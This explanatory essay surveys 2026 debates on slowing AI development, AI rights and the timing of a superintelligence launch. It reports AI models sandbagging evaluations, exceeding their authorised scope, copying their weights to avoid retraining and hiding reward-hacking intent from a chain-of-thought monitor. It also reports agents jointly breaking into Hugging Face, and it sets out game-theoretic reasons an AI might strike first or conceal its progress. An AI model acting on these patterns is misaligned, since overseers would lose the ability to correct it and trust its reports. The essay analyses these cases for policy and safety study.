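For the rest of the slowdown, Amodei relies on capability thresholds, which he prefers to caps on compute. Unlike a compute cap, a threshold stays meaningful as methods improve. It also slows only companies whose safety work has fallen behind.

However, capability thresholds share a weakness with the 2023 letter, since nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it. Testing partly trained versions would help, but a model might do badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra proved able to do. Deciding whether safety has improved enough to match a new capability, the other half of the test, is even harder, because a regulator would have to measure safety and nobody can yet confirm what goals a model has. Amodei's essay proposes no numbers for the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency.

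OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for "evolving limits" on how smart a superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They would also require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

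The second of these requirements is close to Amodei's. The first is more unusual because it limits how capable AI can become as well as how fast it develops. A company subject to a waiting period could eventually build a system of any capability, but OpenAI's limit would require it to stop at some distance above human ability until people became more confident in safety methods or more capable themselves. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

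One of those details is how to measure a model's abilities. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If the probability is one in five, its perplexity is 5, so a lower figure means better prediction. Companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text to get comparable figures. Perplexity may also miss abilities that a model gains later, from reinforcement learning or from working longer on each problem. It also offers no obvious way to compare a model with people, whose intelligence does not consist of predicting the next word.

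OpenAI has started to publish its perplexity figures over time, although competitors can learn from them, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common standard. OpenAI also wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. This is a serious condition because Astra is much harder to monitor than its predecessor. But the post doesn't specify a threshold or a maximum distance from human ability. Diario TI notes that the post relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role.

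Other advocates of pacing would limit what companies use compute for instead of capping the size of each model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. Companies would then have to move compute from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In one illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 percent to 19 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent.

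Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. That is much more than a 90-day wait would achieve in one generation, and companies could earn money from the compute they moved to other work. Chip hours may also be easier to audit than a model's capabilities, although companies would have reason to label capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean still think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement.

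### What companies have given up

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the late summer of 2026. According to *Path to Astra*, the company's own account, it paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until the 28th. OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These interruptions do not seem to have held OpenAI back for long, since by the end of November it had rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its "high" level for self-improvement.

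Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the other measures, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait may get longer.

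Anthropic's six-week training delay is a bigger sacrifice than it sounds. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls it "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress now equals about three months of progress then. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and the results may make the postponed training run more productive, so capabilities could be delayed by less than six weeks.

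Anthropic had also dropped a stronger promise nine months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had removed the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old pledge, outsiders knew in advance when the company would have to stop. The November measures require a real sacrifice, but Anthropic decides when it begins and ends. Amodei accepts that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, so he wants a law.

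Outsiders can check only a few of these sacrifices. They can see that a company has not released a model, but not whether the model was ready or would have sold well. They cannot see when a training run starts or when the company originally planned to start it. They also cannot verify the 14-day wait, because they cannot see which model Anthropic's researchers use. The figure of 18,000 security issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. OpenAI has not quantified how much its September pause set it back against competitors.

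Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9 percent on the day the company announced its measures. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much, though they may also have been reacting to something else.

Embedded evaluators could check much more, since they could compare internal schedules with what happened and look up which models researchers had used. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. But when METR reported on how fast Anthropic was progressing, the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, so the public has to trust METR's judgement where it cannot examine the evidence itself. This is still much better than trusting Anthropic alone, provided that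 METR can see everything it needs and is free to say when it cannot.

### Critics who think pacing is too weak

On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz praises the commitment to embedded evaluators but says the companies have not granted the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. He also supports risk assessments and outside testing, but thinks a company could satisfy them on paper if it wanted to. He accuses Anthropic of having already written one safety framework to comply with a California law and another that it actually uses.

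Amodei's principles partly answer Mowshowitz's objection, since regulators could block training or internal use as well as releases, which would be a real penalty for a bad report. But an inspector also needs to know what counts as a failure, and without stated thresholds a company could dispute every decision. The objection would be much weaker if the law specified some results that automatically stopped a training run.

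Mowshowitz also presses Amodei on why he rejects a pause. Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that also bound China would address the first concern. The benefits are a reason to keep any pause short, but pacing delays them too. The belief that companies can build AI safely is the main justification for continuing even if every country agreed to stop, and Amodei offers little evidence for it. Mowshowitz would like him to say outright whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

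The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, but after reading the sequel he puts the figure at 85. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to a point of no return, six 14-day waits would gain humanity only 84 days. This estimate is generous to Anthropic because he assumes no progress happens during the waits. If the old model keeps working during each wait and each new model doubles the speed of research, the six waits gain about half as much.

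He thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait, or preferably stop, whatever its competitors do, because nobody on course to destroy the world should make a delay conditional on other people's behaviour. This follows if Anthropic's own models are the main danger. If several companies are close to building the same thing, one company's 90-day wait might do little more than change which of them builds it first. Amodei also thinks a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, for example because job candidates ask competitors to match them. That would be a reason to wait as long as the company could without losing its influence, but Amodei has not explained why this should be 14 days.

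American politicians who want a ban make a different objection. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that after the September essay, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Another congressman, Ted Lieu, asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn its models off, now and in the future. When the sequel appeared, Greg Casar, the co-sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

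Casar has found a gap in Amodei's plan, which sets no level of capability that companies may never reach. He made the same point about competition between countries in a radio interview, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), where he said that the finish line of the AI race is at the edge of a cliff. Slowing development helps only if people use the extra time to find a way to stop or change course.

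But supporters of a ban could also use much of what Amodei proposes. Regulators enforcing a ban would need evaluators inside the companies, and a waiting period would give them time to notice that a developer was close to building what the ban prohibits. The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen if safety research doesn't succeed in time. In that case, Amodei's thresholds would amount to a halt if the regulator applied them strictly. The Sanders–Casar bill would not leave the decision to halt to a regulator's judgement about safety.

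### Critics who think pacing is needless

President Trump rejected new restrictions two days after the first essay. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that he called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" and argued that the government already has enough authority over AI companies. He also said that restrictions would benefit China. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that America would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people think, because Chinese companies gain so much from following American ones.

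The incidents of 2026 were real, and the companies reported many of them against their own interest. Trump's supporters can fairly say that the incidents did little damage, and Amodei concedes this about the break-in at Hugging Face. His argument rests on a forecast that capabilities will grow faster than alignment improves, and somebody who expects alignment to keep up has less reason to accept a slowdown. But people can support Amodei's thresholds without first settling that forecast, since the thresholds restrict companies only if safety falls behind. Trump may also be right that the government already has enough authority, but that would be a reason to use that authority instead of passing a new law, not to let the companies set the pace.

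Some people suspect that the companies don't want a slowdown either. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". According to Diario TI, TechCrunch pointed out that a draft Anthropic bill that surfaced in October would have overridden state laws, whereas the proposal in the November essay would let states go further. The delay to pretraining is evidence against Giansiracusa's view, but the draft bill is a good reason to judge Anthropic by the laws it lobbies for as well as by its essays.

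Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, takes a milder position than Trump. According to ETV Bharat, he implied in September that the industry does not need to slow down together, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can decide for itself when to hold a model back. Companies have done so several times this year. But each bears the disadvantage of delay alone, and OpenAI complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The most cautious company then falls furthest behind, so a common rule could reduce the disadvantage even for companies that are already cautious.

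The companies have so far agreed only to a voluntary accord, which no court can enforce. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Amodei says it calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. According to Punto Informatico, a binding law may have a better chance in the new Congress, where the Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could still veto it.

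## Judging proposals that give up performance, liberty or authority instead of time

Pauses, bans and waiting periods delay AI development for the sake of safety. Other proposals let development continue but ask people to give up the best performance, their privacy and freedom, or some of their power over AI systems. Some of these are smaller sacrifices than delay, but others, such as accepting worldwide surveillance or granting rights to AIs, might be impossible to undo.

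### Settling for weaker systems

Whether developers will accept the alignment tax depends mostly on its size. If a safe system were 1 percent worse than an unsafe one, a company could sell it and lose few customers. If it were half as good, a company that sold the unsafe one would take the market.

Early measurements were encouraging. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was better at following instructions. The training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, but mixing in some of the original training text removed most of the loss. People who compared the answers preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so for ordinary users the training was a net improvement. Anthropic found in the same year that similar training weakened small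 models and improved large ones. With GPT-4, RLHF barely changed the average score on multiple-choice exams (73.7 percent before, 74.0 after), but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points on one set of questions.

Safety training may reduce performance more in models that reason at length. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues tested this in *Safety Tax* (2025) on s1.1-32B, an open model, using hard questions in mathematics and science. Training it on examples of short, flat refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered its average accuracy by about 31 percentage points. Training it on examples that included reasoning about each request before the response lowered accuracy by only about 7 points but left many more harmful answers. The loss evidently depends heavily on the training method, so the larger figure is a poor guide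 to what a careful developer would lose.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that filters on one of its Claude models cut the success rate of attempts to get around its safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The filters needed 23.7 percent more computing and blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A year later the company had cut the extra computing to about 1 percent.

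All of these figures concern models much weaker than today's best, and most of them measure how much performance models lose when made to refuse harmful requests. Nobody can measure the equivalent loss for an aligned superintelligence, because nobody knows how to build one.

A more drastic way to give up performance is to build systems that answer and predict but do not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes such a system, called the "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. The system would consider many theories at once, weighting each by how well the evidence supports it. Suppose it gives 90 percent of the weight to a theory on which some action is harmless, and 10 percent to a theory on which the action has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.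 The Scientist AI would report a 3 percent chance of disaster, whereas a system that had settled on the likelier theory would approve the action. Bengio hopes to use the Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems.

The design removes the motive that leads MIRI to expect resistance to shutdown, since a system that pursues no outcome in the world has no reason to resist being turned off. But a user could easily put the motive back. A short program could ask the system which action would most probably make the user rich, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The combination would be an agent, and a capable one if the predictions were accurate. The owner of a Scientist AI, and anyone who steals a copy, would therefore have to keep choosing not to do this. Using the system as a guardrail partly avoids this temptation,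 because it makes an existing agent safer instead of replacing it. However, the guardrail would have to predict the consequences of plans made by systems as capable as itself, and its developers would need evidence that training had produced a predictor with no aims of its own.

Another sacrifice is to leave a model's visible reasoning untrained. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at OpenAI had one model monitor another that was learning to program. The monitor caught 95 percent of certain kinds of cheating when it could read the coding model's chain of thought, and 60 percent when it could see only the model's actions. The researchers then penalised the coding model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer wrote about it. They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", which means leaving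 the reasoning alone even if training it would make the model look better behaved. Later work at OpenAI found another form of this tax, which is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. It can match a larger model and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing.

Designs like GPT-6 Astra's looped Transformers may raise this tax, because developers might have to reject efficient designs as well as one kind of training to keep models readable.

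Users have accepted some of these sacrifices, but mainly when they got something in return. InstructGPT was more pleasant to use than the model it was built from. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which was known for being warm and at times flattering, with the more capable GPT-5. So many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Those customers were willing to use a less capable model because they liked it, not because it was safer. Users also cannot tell whether a model is easy to monitor or would accept correction. But a business that pays for an agent to repair software overnight would notice at once if the agent could only give advice. Small sacrifices may therefore survive in an open market, but giving up agents altogether would require a rule that bound every seller.

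### Living under constant surveillance

Such a rule needs someone to enforce it, and some people think that enforcement will eventually have to reach everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom thinks is due more to luck than to wisdom, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

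Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. If one person in a million would use one, a population of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology would very probably be devastated unless it left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that their citizens plan in secret, no world authority can solve problems that require every state to cooperate, and people have very different motives, including destructive ones.

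People could try to change any of these, or hold back research to avoid drawing black balls. Bostrom doubts that either research or human motives can be controlled well enough, so he puts more weight on policing and global governance. As an extreme case, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He doesn't propose building this today, and he recognises that a tyrant could take it over. But he argues that if the world is vulnerable in this way, refusing to consider such measures could also be fatal.

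Superintelligence is not yet a technology of this kind, because governments can find a frontier training run by monitoring data centres and chip factories rather than individuals. But if a run needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number each year, about 100 chips would be enough after ten years, and one after seventeen. Governments would then need to monitor anyone with a computer, not just the staff of a few companies. The draft international agreement tries to prevent this by restricting research, but enforcing those restrictions also requires some surveillance. A long ban might therefore eventually require mass monitoring, so the two are not clearly alternatives.

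In a 2012 article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI nanny" to delay superintelligence until people understood it better, an option he thought deserved serious study. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from creating a more powerful AI or another technology that threatened its work, and meanwhile help to abolish disease and scarcity. Goertzel wanted it to have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly making itself smarter, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

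The AI nanny would solve the problem of competition by stopping careless developers from racing. But its builders would first have to solve much of the alignment problem and be sure that it would give up power on time. Its limited intelligence would make this easier, though it would still have to be powerful enough to overrule every government on Earth.

The nanny also cannot be both tamper-proof and easy to correct. If its operators can change its goals, whoever takes control of it can rule the world, but if they cannot, nobody can fix a mistake in those goals for up to 200 years. Bostrom's panopticon involves a similar choice between officers who can decide what counts as suspicious and software that nobody may alter.

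Both schemes therefore replace much of the original danger with danger from whoever runs them. This could still be a good exchange. Suppose surveillance lowered the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 2 percent but created a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who thought permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction would accept that exchange, but someone who thought it twice as bad would refuse. Designers can make the exchange better by collecting less information, as in Carl Shulman's idea of machine inspectors that report only treaty violations. That protects people only while nobody can secretly change what the machines report.

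### Giving AIs rights

Other proposals instead have people give something up to the AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what the law could do if developers failed at alignment and went ahead anyway. They grant that forbidding dangerous AIs until alignment improves "might be wise, if feasible", so their proposal is best read as a fallback.

They consider an AI that has its own goals, can anticipate what people will do, and has a real but uncertain chance of winning a conflict with humanity. Under present law, the AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company will want to retrain or delete it as soon as the AI's goals turn out to be wrong. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to act first. The table gives illustrative payoffs, where a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

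| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing, and if the other side stays peaceful, it brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful.

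Several obvious legal remedies fail. Punishment does not deter an AI that already expects deletion. An AI would find it hard to trust a right not to be switched off, because humans gain by violating it and might do so later. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and courts can enforce a bargain of that size. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges give each 5,001, which is more than either could get from a successful surprise attack, so both do better by keeping the peace.

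War remains possible even in this model, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking. The situation has become an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights in law would also help here, because it would publicly signal that humans meant to cooperate.

Comparative advantage is the usual argument for why a very capable AI would still buy labor from people. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either on research worth $10,000 or on repairing ten servers. Each repair costs it $1,000 of research, so it gains by paying a slower human anything less than that. The human earns a good wage despite being worse than the AI at both jobs. Salib and Goldstein argue that such trade could continue long after AIs had overtaken people at everything. It stops being worthwhile if people consume something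 the AI is short of, such as energy, and people would then be no better off than Britain's working horses were when engines replaced them.

### What the rights would cost

If AIs had rights, companies would lose part of what they had paid to build. AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, discusses whether anyone could still make such AIs profitably. An AI could repay its training costs from its earnings, as graduates repay student loans. But a debt that took everything the AI earned would effectively make it property again, with the same reason to rebel.

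People might also have no one to hold responsible when an AI causes harm. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should. A court can trace a corporation's decisions to somebody because corporations are groups of humans, but an AI with its own legal personality could serve as a front. If a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents, its manufacturer might send the victims to a "person" that owned nothing. Chesterman would rather require developers to keep their systems traceable, supervise them and set money aside for damage.

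This objection is weaker against AIs that own substantial property, but a company could create an AI with little property and give it the riskiest work. Lawmakers could respond by making developers share the liability. The deeper disagreement is about when to grant rights. Chesterman is concerned with systems that humans can still control, and Salib and Goldstein agree that rights for those systems would do little for safety. But if humans wait until control is failing, they may be too late to make a credible offer of rights, because legislatures and courts work slowly.

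### A social contract in place of coercion

In November 2026, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya made a more far-reaching proposal in *Against Coercion*, which rejects control altogether. She says developers in effect tell their systems to align or be destroyed. This threat can work only if the system values its own survival and its makers always know more and have more power than it does. She thinks current models already meet the first condition. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus learned that retraining would change its values, and in one setting it took an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere 35 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent when it hadn't learned of the retraining. She argues that the second condition must fail once AIs are faster and more intelligent than their controllers, and that until then the threat gives them a reason to pretend to be aligned.

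Sekatskaya's "Synthetic Social Contract" would make it a crime to delete a qualifying AI and would give the AI ownership of its weights and of the computing it needs to exist. In return, the AI would obey the law, pay taxes and be liable for harm. People would extend these rights gradually, as each side earned the other's trust. Sekatskaya thinks a universal and permanent freeze on superintelligence would be the safest option but sees virtually no chance of one.

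Although both proposals rely on cooperation, they disagree about which rights are safe to give.

| Right of an AI | Salib and Goldstein | Sekatskaya |
|---|---|---|
| To own property | Yes | Yes, including its own weights |
| Not to be deleted | Little use without the right to trade | Essential |
| To change or improve itself | No | Yes, if the change comes from its own character |
| To privacy | Not in general | Authorities would judge its conduct, not police its thoughts |
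| To copy itself | No | Left for public debate |

The rights in the middle of the table would require the largest sacrifices. If developers may not alter an AI without its consent, they give up corrigibility. If they may judge it only by its conduct, they also give up any method that could expose a system that behaves well only while it is weak. Sekatskaya replies that interpretability will not work for long, because a capable system will learn to disguise its internal workings too. If so, the loss is smaller, but people would be trusting an AI because of behaviour that a patient deceiver would also show.

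A developer can offer an AI some continuity without giving up the authority to shut it down. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The company can still switch a model off and correct its successors, but shutdown is less final. However, the company could break its promise, and keeping the weights doesn't help an AI whose goal requires it to be running.

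### Whether a stronger party would keep the bargain

An agreement between humans and AIs would begin when both sides needed it, but the hard case is if the AIs later become far stronger. Salib and Goldstein use a simple model to show what each side could demand. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent from fighting. The AI would therefore leave humans up to 60 percent to avoid a war. Changing the share destroyed and the odds of winning shows how these amounts shift as the AI gains strength.

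| AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | Most the AI would leave to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 95% | 1% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Some room for a bargain always remains, and 0.2 percent of a vastly richer world might support everybody comfortably, much like Robin Hanson's hope that people could live on a small share of the machines' wealth. But no earlier contract fixes the share, and a party that can win easily can reopen the terms whenever it likes. The model also leaves out the possibility that this party wants the last 0.2 percent for something that matters to it.

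The result about 1,667 exchanges is also less secure than it looks, because it assumes that trade continues. If each exchange has a fixed chance of being the last, perhaps because the AI will soon do the work itself, trade is worth 3 divided by that chance. It then beats a successful surprise attack only if the chance is below 0.06 percent. An AI that expected to become overwhelmingly strong would do best to trade until then and attack afterwards. People who foresaw this would have reason to attack first, which would give the AI a reason to hide its progress.

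Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI has no incentive to cooperate if it can win at almost no cost and gains nothing from trade. In that case, they write, "we are dead either way". They also admit that property might help a moderately strong AI become that powerful, so they would attach duties to its rights. For example, it could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own capabilities without human oversight. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it in proportion to what it had done. They conclude that rights would reduce the danger on balance, but their model assumes that conflict is practically certain without rights. Anyone who expects humans to keep such an AI under control for some time has more reason to worry about making it rich.

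Sekatskaya offers several reasons why even a superintelligence might stay loyal. It might have made human-friendly values part of its identity and refuse to delete them, as a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed all concern for babies. It might depend on human society for power stations and chip factories, and so see no point in risking a war. Or there might be many superintelligences, and the others would unite against one that tried to take over.

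The first reason is good, but it amounts to saying that the AI is aligned, in which case the contract is much less necessary. AIs may depend on human industry for years, though robots would gradually end that dependence. Mutual policing could last longer, since the AIs doing the policing would be as strong as the offenders. But it would protect people only if the AIs did not prefer to divide the world among themselves, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July cooperated easily. Sekatskaya says that her contract guarantees nothing, and argues that permanent control is certain to fail. That certainty is hard to justify while nobody knows how far oversight methods can improve.

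The bargain is most credible for AIs of roughly human strength. It could keep the peace with them for a while, as long as something else stopped them from becoming much stronger, so it would work best alongside a limit on capability.

### Whether people could live well under a superintelligence

The economist Jakub Growiec asks what would make the future good for humanity if people handed over control and the AIs treated them kindly. The loss of control might come so slowly that nobody objected in time. An AI could at first leave people free to decide whatever mattered little to it, and later narrow that freedom. People might give up the early decisions willingly and then find they had no choice about the rest, though they might also look back and be glad.

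Much would depend on what the superintelligence was trying to achieve. If it aimed only at health and long life, it might forbid mountaineering and wine. If it gave people whatever they asked for, it could also shape what they asked for, and people it had taught to be content would say that all was well. It could avoid both problems by protecting people's ability to run their own lives, even when they chose badly. But it would then have to decide how bad a choice to allow, and whether to let people build a rival to it.

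Some people would see little wrong with handing authority to a superintelligence. They already have little influence over the governments and markets they live under, and a wise ruler who ended disease and poverty would be a great improvement on most of history. Others would resent the loss of control even if they were treated well, like a resident of an excellent nursing home who is fond of the staff but minds that the front door is locked. The two groups could not safely try the arrangement and compare their experiences, because people who came to regret it could reverse it only if the superintelligence agreed.

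## Calculating what a delay costs and when it is worth it

The harm from a delay is easier to count than the harm from handing authority to a machine, which people may notice only when they want that authority back. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. A superintelligence that worked as intended might save most of them. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is in no danger.

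His calculations use the person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. Similar calculations give a very different answer under the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model considers only launching a superintelligence today or never launching one. If it is never launched, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a global life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

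If a catastrophe has probability *x* and would kill everyone at once, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97 percent. At 97 percent, for example, the average is 3 percent of 1,400 years, or 42 years.

The limit falls quickly if the medicine is less effective. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, (1 − *x*) × 60 would have to exceed 40, so the limit would be 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

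These figures are break-even points for one measure, average life expectancy, and not recommendations. The 42-year average combines a 97 percent chance that everyone dies at once with a 3 percent chance that people live for centuries, so no one would live the average. Bostrom told one reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable" based on this model. The model also leaves out the most obvious alternative, launching later when the risk is lower.

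### When to stop waiting

In the waiting model, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one. Life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. Safety research reduces the catastrophe probability *P* at a continuous rate *k*.

Consider somebody deciding whether to wait one more year. (Strictly, the reasoning applies to a very short wait, but a year makes the quantities easier to picture.) Waiting has three effects:

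1. The person gets about one more year of ordinary life before the launch.
2. The catastrophe probability falls by *kP*. Since a successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years, this gains *kP*/*m*₁ years.
3. The person may die before the launch. The chance of this is *m*₀, and it would cost them everything the launch was worth, which is (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss:

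1 + *kP*/*m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying everything by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *P* gives

*P* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

The best time to launch is therefore as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀). If safety research makes no progress, *k* is zero and the limit is again 97 percent.

The appendix to Bostrom's paper reaches this rule by another route. It writes total life expectancy as a function of the launch date *t*, with a starting risk of *p*₀:

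*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch and the second counts the years they can expect after it. The maximum is at

*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*₀(*k* + *m*₀)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

which is the time the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to the threshold. If the risk starts below the threshold, the best date is today.

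The formula requires converting yearly progress into a continuous rate, *k*. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *k* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The table covers three rates of progress, each with an initial catastrophe probability of 50 percent.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | *k* | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait | Average life expectancy |
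|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69% | None | 700 years |
| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years | 910 years |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,231 years |

The waits match those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a 50 percent starting risk. One other entry in the paper's table seems to be a mistake. For a 95 percent starting risk and progress of 1 percent a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80 percent starting risk, but the paper's formula gives 31.4 years.

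The middle rate gives the longest wait. Starting from a 50 percent risk, research that removes 1 percent of the risk a year lowers it by only half a percentage point in the first year, while 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit from a launch, so the delay isn't worth it. At 50 percent a year, research removes nearly all of the risk within four years, and waiting longer gains little. At 10 percent, the first year removes five percentage points and the tenth still removes about two, so waiting remains worthwhile for much longer. The wait is longest, at 9.6 years, if research removes about 7.5 percent of the risk a year. Below about 2.3 percent a year, launching at once is best in the model.

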